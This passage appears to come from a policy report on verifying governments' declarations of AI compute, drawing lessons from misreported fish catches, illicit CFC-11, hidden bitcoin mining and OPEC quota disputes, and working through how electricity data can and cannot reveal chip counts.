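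Watson compared the reports with an ecological model. Fish depend on the growth of marine plants, mostly plankton, so two seas with similar plant growth and depth should support similar catches. FAO's data give only the very large sea area in which a catch was made, so Watson first had to estimate where the fish came from. He divided the ocean into about 180,000 cells, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and assigned every reported catch to cells where the species lives and the country has fishing rights. China had reported 53 percent of its catch in the 1990s only as "miscellaneous" fish, crustaceans or molluscs. Watson filled in the likely species from the catches of Taiwan and South Korea. He then fitted a simple model to all the cells:

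catch per square kilometer ≈ effect of plant growth + effect of log(depth) + effect of their interaction

The reported catches implied more than 10 tonnes per square kilometer a year across about 367,500 square kilometers off China's coast. The world average was 0.22 tonnes. Elsewhere, rates that high occurred mostly in exceptionally productive waters, such as those off Peru, where currents bring nutrients up from the deep. The model predicted 2 to 5 tonnes for most of the Chinese coast. Its predictions for the northwest and western central Pacific put China's average annual catch there in the 1990s at 2.7 million tonnes, 64 percent below the reported figure.

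Watson warned against taking that last number literally. He had scaled the predictions to add up to the official world total, so the model redistributed the reported catch among the cells without estimating the true amount. Watson and Pauly used an expanded model in a *Nature* paper later in 2001. According to Science News, they estimated that the 1999 catch in China's waters was barely half the official figure.

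A large gap between a report and a model can also mean that the model is missing something. Watson and colleagues considered whether China's huge fleet might explain the catches, but most of its boats had little engine power. They also considered whether the catches included fish from distant waters. China's reports did not say where its boats had fished, so FAO's staff assigned any catch they could not place elsewhere to the waters off China. But the distant fleet's catches were too small to explain the gap.

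*Marine seafood production via intense exploitation and cultivation in China*, published in 2020, reopens the question of whether China overstated its catches. Watson and Pauly left fishing effort out of their model because they assumed that most fisheries were already taking close to the maximum the sea could sustain. Later research found that many were not. The world's oceans might even yield twice as much if fishers removed the large predators and then caught the smaller species those predators ate. This has probably happened in China, so its catches could be unusually high without any false reporting. Martinez faced a similar difficulty because autocracies' economies might simply grow differently, and he too needed evidence from outside the model.

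FAO already had other evidence of a likely problem with China's figures. *Fishery Statistics*, its reply to the *Nature* paper, calls the model "a valid additional indication of a likely problem" and compares the amount of fish available per person, as implied by China's production and trade figures, with the amount people reported eating in household surveys. The gap had been growing since the mid-1990s. Part of it may have been innocent, because fish farms used large quantities of the catch as feed while the statistics assumed that people had eaten it. But FAO had seen Chinese officials correct similar errors before, when they lowered meat production figures by about 25 percent after the first national agricultural census in 1997.

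China rejected the finding that it overreported its fish catch. The head of its fisheries bureau called the figures "basically correct", according to the Associated Press's *China disputes claim it overreports fish catch* (2001). On a background page about its statistics, FAO wrote that it had met "strong denial and political opposition" from the agriculture ministry and had obtained no corrections after more than six years of work.

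China corrected its catch figures using its 2006 agricultural census, which was the first to cover fisheries, according to GreenFacts, a website that summarizes scientific reports. In 2008 it lowered its total catch for 2006 by more than 2 million tonnes. FAO's *Trends in fisheries and aquaculture* puts the reduction for sea fishing at 13.3 percent. China later lowered its figures for 2009 to 2016 too, according to FAO's *Capture fisheries production*. These revisions make it very likely that Watson and Pauly were right about the direction of the error. They give less support to the size of the estimate, since a cut of 13 percent is much smaller than one of almost half, even allowing for the different years.

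The error also affected the world total. The Irish Times (2002) reported that, with the model's estimates in place of the official Chinese figures, the world catch had been shrinking by 350,000 tonnes a year since 1988, although the official total seemed stable or rising. Without the Peruvian anchoveta, whose catch fluctuates wildly, the decline was 660,000 tonnes a year. FAO objected that leaving out the anchoveta arbitrarily made the decline look worse. It also said its warnings about overfishing relied mainly on direct assessments of fish stocks, which did not depend on China's reports.

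### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end production by 2010. According to their reports to the UN Environment Programme, production had been close to zero since 2006.

Nobody can keep CFC-11 in one country once it has escaped. It mixes through the whole atmosphere within a few years and lasts for decades, so a few remote stations can measure how much the world is emitting. The calculation is a budget:

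emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

amount destroyed = amount in the air / average lifetime

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years for CFC-11. In the 2000s the air contained about 245 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or very roughly 5.9 million tonnes, so about 100,000 tonnes broke down each year. But the amount in the air fell by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. With a more detailed version of this calculation, they found that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012.

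Emissions of that size did not prove cheating, because in 2008 old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11, which was slowly leaking out. Scientists expected that as this "bank" emptied, the atmospheric concentration would fall 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before. It fell at a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year instead, but they might have misjudged how much CFC-11 the foam was releasing.

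From mid-2015 to mid-2017 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by only 1.0 part per trillion a year. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. All three of their measurement systems recorded the slower decline. Other long-lived gases, including two other CFCs, showed no comparable change, which made an instrument fault or a general change in the atmosphere less likely.

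They then tested the innocent explanations. Changes in the winds that carry air to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys CFC-11, could have slowed its removal. In computer simulations, such changes explained part of the slower decline in concentration, and the true increase in emissions may have been as little as half the first estimate. But when the simulations kept emissions constant, the concentration fell faster than it did in reality. Old foam was an unlikely source because it would have had to release its gas twice as fast as 15 years earlier. Demolishing old buildings should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions declined between 2008 and 2014. Accidental production at other chemical plants would have been fairly small. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making new CFC-11 and not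 reporting it.

Researchers first inferred that the source was in the Northern Hemisphere, because the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the two hemispheres had grown by 50 percent. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. Calculations also traced the air's path over the previous 30 days back to eastern Asia.

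Hawaii is too far away to show much more, because a plume spreads out as it travels. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) therefore combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models that trace the movement of air backwards. It found an extra 7,000 tons a year coming from eastern China from about 2013, particularly from in or around Shandong and Hebei provinces (Eos). That is roughly half of the global increase that Montzka and colleagues had estimated. The source of the rest is less certain, partly because the monitoring networks have gaps in their coverage of regional emissions (The Conversation, 2019).

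Investigations in China supported the atmospheric data. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and *The New York Times* had reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China also fell. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, but emissions had been rising since 2013 by the time Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018.

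Air measurements also detect only the gas that escapes. Much of the illegal CFC-11 went into new foam and will leak out over decades. Scientists knew the annual emissions to within about 20 percent, but their estimates of how much the illegal production had added to the stock of unreleased CFC-11 by 2020 ranged from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mines resemble AI data centers more closely than fishing boats or foam factories do, because both are buildings full of specialized chips that use a lot of electricity. A mine's chips make enormous numbers of guesses at the solution to a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds a solution adds the next block to bitcoin's public ledger and earns new coins. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate.

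Anyone can estimate the hash rate of the whole network from the ledger:

hash rate ≈ difficulty × 2^32 / average seconds between blocks

Bitcoin's difficulty is a published number that determines how rare solutions are. If half of the world's mining machines stop, blocks arrive half as often until the difficulty adjusts. Miners cannot hide their contribution to the total computing power, because they earn money only by publishing solutions. But the ledger does not record where the machines are.

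The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research institute at the University of Cambridge, used data from mining pools to estimate where miners were located. Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares out the income. The pool's operator can see the IP addresses of their machines, which usually indicate a country. Several pools gave the Cambridge researchers monthly totals by location, and the researchers assumed that the rest of the network had the same distribution. These pools accounted for less than half of the world's hash rate, and some had been founded in China, so the sample may have contained too many Chinese miners.

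In the Cambridge data, China's share of world bitcoin mining fell from about three quarters in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. The government announced a crackdown in May 2021. The recorded share was zero in July and August, then jumped to about 22 percent in September and was still 21 percent in January 2022. In August, an outsider using only this source would have concluded that the ban had worked completely.

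An industry of that size cannot appear in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought that many miners had continued in secret and disguised their addresses. If a miner sends its traffic through a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), the pool records that server's address instead of the miner's. The researchers believed that Chinese miners first used foreign servers, then felt safe enough to switch to Chinese ones, which made them visible again. Disguised addresses would also explain the large shares recorded for Germany and Ireland, where there was little evidence of large mines.

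Most Chinese machines, however, probably did stop for at least some weeks, because the world's hash rate fell by roughly half between May and July 2021, a drop about as large as China's entire estimated share in April. Part of the jump in September may have come from machines that had restarted. The pool data cannot show how many miners had restarted and how many had been running in disguise all along.

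### How data centers compare

CFC-11 is the most successful of these examples, mainly because the gas escapes, spreads and has no natural source. Heat also escapes from a data center, since nearly all the electricity the center uses turns into heat that has to leave the building. But the heat from 15 megawatts of AI chips is the same as the heat from 15 megawatts of other servers, and it is undetectable a short distance away. Scientists could measure total CFC-11 emissions without knowing where any of the factories were, but no instrument can measure a country's AI compute this way, so an outsider who relies on heat has to look at the right building.

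AI also has no counterpart to Bitcoin's public ledger. Miners must publish their results to get paid, while a developer can train a model on a closed network and publish nothing. Internet addresses would be even less reliable for locating AI chips than they are for locating mining machines.

AI compute also lacks a long, stable baseline. Montzka and colleagues could recognize a 25 percent increase in CFC-11 emissions because emissions had been almost constant for ten years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute is growing fast enough to increase by 25 percent in about ten weeks. A sudden rise in a country's power use or chip imports would therefore be poor evidence of a hidden facility, because legitimate growth looks much the same. A baseline would be more useful under an agreement that froze the stock of chips, since any growth would then need an explanation.

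Models that estimate AI compute have a firmer basis than those that estimate fish catches, because engineers know how much electricity an H100 needs far more exactly than ecologists know how many fish a square kilometer of sea can support. Still, the dispute about fishing effort is a reason for caution about national totals. A model that leaves out the age of a country's chips would make a government with unusually new equipment look as though it had exaggerated its compute, and one with old equipment look as though it had concealed some.

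Whether a second source exists depends on where the chips come from. Household surveys helped FAO because the respondents had no part in reporting catches. Foreign chip companies' sales records are independent in the same way, and a verifier could check declared stocks against them, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. These records do not cover chips that a country makes itself.

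## Why a government would overstate or understate its compute

A government could overstate or understate its AI compute, depending on what it stands to gain. Chinese officials overstated fish catches because larger catches helped their careers, while Chinese foam makers used banned CFC-11 that nobody reported. The likely direction matters to a verifier because an inspector can ask to see chips that a government has declared, but has to find the ones it left out.

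### A percentage cut and a cap

Suppose that a country holds 400,000 H100e when an agreement takes effect. One version of the agreement makes every country halve its declared compute, and another caps every country at 300,000 H100e. What the country ends up with depends on what it declares:

| Declaration | After halving the declared stock | Under a cap of 300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 (100,000 hidden) | 150,000 + 100,000 hidden = 250,000 | 300,000 + 100,000 hidden = 400,000 |
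| 400,000 (accurate) | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 600,000 (200,000 invented) | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 800,000 (400,000 invented) | 400,000 | 300,000 |

Under the cap, the government keeps everything by hiding 100,000 H100e and gains nothing by exaggerating. Under the halving, it keeps everything by declaring twice what it has. Hiding chips also pays a little under a percentage cut, because the cut does not touch hidden chips. If c is the share that countries must give up, then, until the government has kept its whole stock:

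extra compute kept per invented H100e = 1 − c

extra compute kept per hidden H100e = c

Under a 20 percent cut, each H100e a government invents lets it keep 0.8 H100e more, and each one it hides lets it keep 0.2 more. Hiding gains more than inventing only when the cut exceeds half. The chips a government keeps by exaggerating are also legal and can run openly, whereas hidden chips have to stay hidden for as long as the agreement lasts. But a government that declares 800,000 H100e must show that it has got rid of 400,000 that never existed. That would be hard under the draft by Scher and colleagues, with its serial numbers and certified destruction, and fairly easy if governments declared only a national total. A government that expects a percentage cut can also raise its starting point honestly, by buying more chips before the count.

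Oil exporters are having this argument now. OPEC+, an alliance of oil-exporting countries that limits its members' output, decided in November 2025 to base its 2027 limits on each member's maximum sustainable capacity (Argus Media, *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines*, 2025). Each limit would be the same percentage of capacity, EnterpriseAM reports, so members gain from a high assessment. Consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026), while Iraq says it is 5.2 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*). If the limit were 80 percent of capacity, the higher figure would let Iraq pump another 240,000 barrels a day. Iraq and Kazakhstan challenged the consultants' findings, and on November 29 the group put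 off using them. Iraq may be right, since OPEC+ has not pumped freely for over five years, which makes maximum capacity difficult to judge, as BOE Report notes.

Saudi Arabia had the opposite interest in June 2025, when its limit was already fixed at 9.37 million barrels a day. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that it had produced 9.8 million. According to Energy Connects' *Saudis Ask OPEC Watchers for Data Change to Meet Quota* (2025), the Saudis asked the firms that supply OPEC with independent estimates to report oil supplied to the market instead of oil produced, which left out barrels put into storage. By that measure, the figure was 9.352 million barrels a day, just under the limit. The Saudis openly sought a different definition and didn't deny pumping the oil. A government near a compute cap could similarly argue that spare chips in a warehouse, or chips waiting for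 repair, should not count.

### Prestige, investment and secrecy

Governments also have reasons to misstate their compute that are unrelated to the terms of an agreement. A large total brings prestige. In 2024 an institute under China's industry ministry put the country's computing power at 246 exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 operations per second), or 26 percent of the world's total, second only to the United States, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). A large total may also attract investors and AI companies. A government might exaggerate to deter rivals, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did with long-range missiles in the late 1950s. His bluff backfired because many Americans believed it and demanded more missiles of their own.

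Export controls can give a government reason to understate or overstate its compute. If its companies hold smuggled chips, declaring those chips would help the exporting country find the smugglers. But the same government might exaggerate its stock of domestically made chips to persuade the exporting country that the controls are pointless.

A government may leave data centers out of its declarations to protect military secrets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use a list of data centers to choose targets, but point out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They consider it far more sensitive to declare how compute is used, since that would involve the models and algorithms. Civilian and military computing are also hard to separate. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure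 Surge* (2025), by an intelligence firm and an American policy group, found that at least 88 of 856 organizations involved in China's AI data centers had ties to the military, the defense industry or entities under American sanctions. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out could put its chips on a military base. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because it could make verification much harder.

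### False figures from below

A national declaration adds up figures from many companies and local governments, so it can be false even if no one in the capital lied. China's data center boom gave local officials strong reasons to promise a lot of compute. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes how towns and counties there compete for data centers. Jiashan, a little-known county near Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a site with a declared 15,000 petaflops, which equals about 15,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. Local officials said it would process data faster than traditional American supercomputers. That comparison may mean little, because supercomputer rankings measure speed on 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process much more slowly.

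Much of the computing capacity that local governments built or promised has had few users. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* reports that local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched over 500 AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating. It also reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing resources stood unused. A project manager quoted in w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* said that investors and local governments had built on speculation, expecting the state and its companies to buy the capacity. More than 100 projects were canceled in the 18 months before the article, compared with 11 in 2023. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* also attributes the overbuilding to competition between governments.

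*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity. The reporting on idle sites shows a motive for false figures, but it does not show that local officials reported chips they did not have. Idle chips belong in a declaration of installed compute, but an outsider who estimated compute from electricity alone would mistake an honest declaration of them for an exaggeration.

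Beijing has itself tried to stop false local reporting. *China Data Fraud Spreads* (Lelyveld, 2012) says that the National Bureau of Statistics ordered 700,000 companies to report to it directly so that local officials could not inflate their numbers. A central government in this position might welcome outside data, but it might also benefit from false local reports. If it hid 50,000 H100e while local officials invented another 50,000, the national total would be correct, and only checks of individual sites could reveal either lie.

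Honest errors come mainly from vague definitions. Strider and SCSP counted more than 750 exaflops of Chinese AI compute, against an official target of 105 for 2025, but their count included announced capacity as well as capacity in operation. Of the 207 data centers they identified, 101 had only been announced, and two were in Indonesia and the Philippines. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies to lease almost 4 gigawatts of data center capacity abroad by 2029, in addition to hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies. Unless an agreement specifies whether compute counts toward the country where it is located or the country whose companies use it, two governments could both declare the same chips, or neither might. Electricity figures have similar problems. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* cites an official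 report that put Chinese data centers' consumption in 2020 at 200 terawatt-hours, while some estimates for 2025 are as low as 100. Consumption cannot plausibly have halved during a building boom, so the figures must cover different things or be based on poor measurements.

No government has had to declare its AI compute under an international agreement, so evidence on how democracies would behave must come from other statistics. In his Harris School of Public Policy interview, Martinez says that governments of all types are tempted to make their economies look healthier than they are, and that a free press and an independent legislature restrain democratic ones. These restraints are incomplete, and a gap in the data is harder to prosecute than a false number. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* tested whether American local governments switched off air pollution monitors when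 they expected bad air, and found that the timing of gaps in several metropolitan areas fitted that explanation.

### When a proxy becomes a test

A proxy is most trustworthy while nobody has a reason to distort it. Jeremy Wallace's *Juking the Stats?* (2014) compared the GDP growth of Chinese provinces with their electricity data at politically sensitive times. The electricity figures drew less attention than GDP, so officials had less reason to distort them, and a gap between the two was more likely to come from distorted GDP figures.

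Chinese electricity figures became less reliable as an economic indicator whenever officials had to meet a target for them. Before 2010, some provincial leaders imposed blackouts to meet energy-saving goals, according to Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice*. In 2012, the pressure was to report higher figures. Local officials ordered power plant managers not to tell Beijing how far demand had fallen, according to power executives cited in the Taipei Times (2012). A reliable foreign measurement of electricity use would have exposed the false reports of 2012, but it would have confirmed the earlier low figures, because the blackouts really did reduce consumption.

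In February 2020, Beijing used electricity consumption to check how many businesses had reopened after the first wave of Covid-19. Caixin's *Lights Are On but No One's Working* (2020) reports that Hangzhou wanted companies' electricity use on one Saturday to reach 75 percent of its January 8 level. A civil servant there said that officials told factories to leave their equipment idling all day and offices to keep their computers and air conditioners on. The civil servant estimated that only 40 percent of the businesses in one industrial park had really resumed work. Many companies preferred wasting a little money on subsidized power to annoying local officials.

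Caixin had to find other evidence, much of it from company insiders and civil servants. In the city of Botou, where factories on the official list of reopened businesses were not producing, road traffic was still less than half of the previous year's average. Nobody had set a target for traffic, which is a reason for a verifier to use several proxies and keep some of them secret. Caixin's use of insiders and civil servants also supports the view of Scher and colleagues that whistleblowers can provide information that foreign inspectors could not otherwise get.

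Air pollution data are a better measure of how far officials will distort a number their superiors judge them by. Chinese cities used to report their own readings, and the government counted days below a certain pollution level as "blue-sky days". Honest readings should be about as common just above the cut-off as just below it. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined readings from 2001 to 2010 and found that, in about half of the cities, reported PM10 (the concentration of particles up to 10 micrometers across) had a suspicious break at the cut-off. The suspicious readings tended to come on days when they were hardest to detect.

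This test can reveal tampering near a threshold but says little about the rest of the data. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the government's switch to automatic monitoring, which gave local officials less opportunity to alter the numbers. They collected news reports to find the exact date of the switch in 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations, then compared reported pollution shortly before and after it. In simplified form:

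reported PM10 = smooth trend over time + τ × automation + error

Automation is 0 before a city changes its reporting system and 1 after. The air should not suddenly become dirtier on the day of the change, so τ, the jump in the readings that day, measures how much the old readings understated pollution. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately after the switch to automated monitoring and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) puts the average increase at 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter. The estimate was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities and statistically significant in 33 of them, so the understatement was widespread, though the data cannot establish it for each city. Some of the increase might be due to the new equipment, if it read higher than the old. People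 also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the switch, which suggests that the false readings had kept them from protecting themselves.

The improvement came from changing who controlled the measurement, which China's central government could order because it had authority over the cities. No one has that authority over governments that declare AI compute, so they would have to agree to let someone else install the meters. Thresholds would probably cause problems here too. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a verifier should expect many clusters just below 16 H100e, some of them real and others parts of a larger cluster split up on paper.

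### Which compute proxies a government could distort

Electricity use is the easiest proxy to inflate. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 15 megawatts, or 131 gigawatt-hours a year. An empty building with electric heaters could draw the same amount and give off the same heat. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $10.5 million a year, while buying 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million at 2025 prices. Local officials may already have a reason to waste electricity. China's national computing hubs must meet strict utilization targets, according to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026), and running pointless calculations would raise measured utilization.

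Making a real data center look smaller is harder, since the chips need the power and the heat has to go somewhere. The government could alter the utility's figures or generate electricity on the site. The cost and the risk of exposure differ by proxy:

| Proxy | To suggest more compute | To suggest less compute | Who else holds data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity use | Run heaters or pointless calculations | Alter utility records, or generate power on site | Few outsiders, except where countries share a grid |
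| Chip trade and production | Invent domestic production | Import through intermediaries | Foreign chipmakers and customs offices |
| Satellite images | Build empty halls with cooling equipment | Use older industrial buildings or underground sites | Foreign governments and commercial satellite companies |

Nobody knows how well a determined government could conceal its compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways of enforcing AI agreements, describes active concealment as under-investigated and its possible range as very uncertain.

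Martinez found that autocracies mainly exaggerate the parts of GDP that no third party records. By the same logic, a government should be more willing to lie about domestic chips than about imported chips, because the foreign seller has sales records. China could invent or conceal Huawei chips more safely than Nvidia chips. The United States, however, could press Nvidia to withhold its sales records from a foreign verifier.

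Foreign data are of little use if the parties reject them. *OPEC Oil Production Data* explains that OPEC turned to outside estimates because many governments kept their production secret or published numbers that analysts distrusted. OPEC averages estimates from several firms and agencies to judge whether members have kept to their limits. But the members choose the sources, and in 2022 they voted to replace the IEA, which represents oil-consuming countries, with two consultancies, according to S&P Global. EnterpriseAM reports that Russia, Venezuela and Iran later objected to having an American firm assess their capacity. China could object to Nvidia's sales records for the same reason, and the United States could object to a count of its data centers from Chinese satellites.

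## Electricity use as a check on declared compute

AI chips need electricity, so a declared stock of chips implies a certain demand for power. Outsiders can compare that demand with grid records, permits and meter readings. Engineers can estimate power demand from a chip count fairly accurately if they know the type of chip, but estimating a chip count from power demand is much less accurate. The most detailed records also belong to companies and agencies in the country being checked.

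### From chips to electricity

The conversion multiplies six numbers:

electricity used = chips × server power per chip × IT overhead × PUE × utilization × hours

Server power per chip is the chip's power plus its share of the power used by the processors, memory and fans in the same server. Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. IT overhead covers computing equipment outside these servers, such as network switches. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its guide to estimating data center size, sets this overhead at 1.14 for all chips, based partly on an Nvidia reference design. PUE adds cooling and electrical losses. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, assumes an average PUE of 1.3 for AI facilities. Utilization here means the site's average power as a share of its maximum.

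For 100,000 H100s running for a year at 70 percent utilization, the steps are:

AI servers: 100,000 × 1,275 W = 127.5 MW

all computing equipment: 127.5 MW × 1.14 = 145 MW

whole site: 145 MW × 1.3 = 189 MW

electricity in a year: 189 MW × 0.7 × 8,760 hours = 1.16 TWh

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The site would draw 189 megawatts with every chip at full power and about 132 megawatts on average.

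These figures are probably somewhat high, because manufacturers rate a server by the most power it can draw. SMC, a company that rents out Nvidia servers, measured an average draw of about 9.5 kilowatts in servers with eight H100s, 7 percent below the rating. For the roughly 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus, the formula gives 378 megawatts, while the site required about 300. Some of the gap may come from counting network switches and storage twice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the group's method for chip clusters, assumes that the 1,275 watts already include them. Without a separate allowance for them, the estimate for the site with 100,000 H100s would be 166 megawatts.

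Utilization is the hardest of the six numbers to know from outside. It differs from the share of theoretical speed that a training job achieves, since a chip can draw nearly full power while doing half the operations it could in theory. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports tests on the American supercomputer Kestrel, where an H100 drew 696 watts under a demanding benchmark and 72.5 watts when idle. To estimate power between such extremes, Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report by the IEA, use a straight line:

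server power = idle power + share of capacity in use × (maximum power − idle power)

By these measurements, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts at full load and 7 when idle, not counting the rest of their servers. A site's yearly electricity use therefore depends on both how many chips it had and how busy they were.

### From electricity back to chips

If an outsider knows only that a site used 1.16 TWh in a year, the site's PUE could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.5. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the Chinese average in 2023 was 1.48, according to Caixin Global's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China's Power Grid* (2025). Newer Chinese sites should have lower PUEs, because regulators require 1.25 or less for large new data centers and 1.2 or less in the national computing hubs, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top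 60 GW by 2030*.

Utilization is even less certain. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) tried values from 0.48 to 0.70 for very large American sites. A cluster that trains models continuously could exceed that range, and one with few customers could fall far below it.

The type of chip matters most. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tracks the energy use of AI services, lists a rated power of 300 watts for Amazon's Trainium2 and 1,000 for Nvidia's B200. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Microsoft's planned Fairwater site will need 3.3 gigawatts for about 5 million H100e. That is 0.66 kilowatts per H100e, against 1.89 for the H100s in the example. The table shows how much compute the same 1.16 TWh could represent:

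| Assumption about the site | Estimated compute (H100e) |
| --- | --- |
| H100s, PUE 1.3, utilization 0.7 | 100,000 |
| The same with a PUE of 1.1 | 118,000 |
| The same with a PUE of 1.5 | 87,000 |
| The same with a utilization of 0.5 | 140,000 |
| The same with a utilization of 0.9 | 78,000 |
| Equipment as efficient as Fairwater's, utilization 0.7 | 286,000 |
| H100s, PUE 1.5, utilization 0.9 | 67,000 |
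| Equipment as efficient as Fairwater's, utilization 0.5 | 401,000 |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest, and old or idle chips would widen the range. A government could declare anything from 67,000 to 400,000 H100e at this site without contradicting the electricity figure.

Better records would narrow the range. An outsider with hourly load data would not need to guess the utilization, as long as all the chips were busy at some point in the year. The highest reading would be close to 189 megawatts. If sales records also showed that the site had bought only H100s, the estimate would be between 87,000 and 118,000 chips, with the remaining uncertainty coming from the PUE.

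### Why national totals cannot reveal one site

Most governments publish national electricity statistics, so any foreign party can get them. The United States used 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to official figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. China used nearly 5,100 TWh in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026). The example site would barely register in either total. It would be easier to notice in the figures for a single state or province, some of which Guidi and colleagues and Caixin Global report:

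| Area | Electricity use in a year (TWh) | Share of 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | about 10,200 (twice the first half of 2026) | 0.01 percent |
| United States | 4,195 | 0.03 percent |
| Texas | 475 | 0.24 percent |
| Sichuan province | about 400 | 0.3 percent |
| Indiana, Michigan or Tennessee | about 100 each | 1.2 percent |

An outsider would have to predict American electricity consumption to within 0.03 percent to detect the site in the national total, and ordinary changes are far larger than that. Chu (2026), in *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity*, reports that China's peak load rose from 1,518 to 1,551 gigawatts over four days that July, partly because of air conditioning. The increase was about 175 times the site's maximum load. An official quoted in Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026)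 expects China's consumption to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, which would add the equivalent of the example site every 17 hours.

Using a narrower category of electricity consumption helps only a little. China reports consumption by "internet data services" separately, and it was 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 44 percent more than a year earlier. The site would account for just over 1 percent of that consumption and about 4 percent of the increase. A government that wanted to hide the site could also leave its consumption out of the category or record it under another one.

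National totals are more informative in smaller countries. Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts would equal about 5 percent of American power generation but 90 percent of Britain's. The example site would therefore use about 0.4 percent of Britain's electricity. That is still hard to detect, but ten such sites would be noticeable.

### Records from the region and the site

At the regional level, extra electricity use is easier to notice where existing data centers use little. Guidi and colleagues' central estimate is that 142 very large data centers in Virginia used 21 TWh in a year, while two in Wyoming used 1.2 TWh. Another 1.16 TWh would add about 6 percent to Virginia's figure and nearly double Wyoming's. However, regional statistics often come from the officials a verifier wants to check. Officials in China, for example, were responsible for false electricity reports in 2012.

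The most informative single record is the load at the site's own substation, which converts high-voltage power to a level the buildings can use. A utility that measures this load hourly knows the site's peak demand, but a foreign party normally has no right to the readings. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a country could get grid data through espionage or install its own devices to measure grid activity. Installing such devices would be hard to do in secret, so a treaty would probably have to provide for it.

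Records from before a site opens are easier to get in some countries. Developers apply to a grid operator for a connection and state how much power they want, and in the United States some of this information becomes public. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, reported new requests in 2024, many from large data centers. A connection request is weak evidence of compute, because developers cancel or shrink many projects.

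American data centers also usually need air quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and many local governments put the documents online. The permits list the number and size of the generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. But according to Epoch AI, the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. Epoch AI compared six sources for OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, including company statements, its own chip estimates and the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The resulting estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Any foreign government could repeat most of this work, but it could do much less in countries where such documents are not online.

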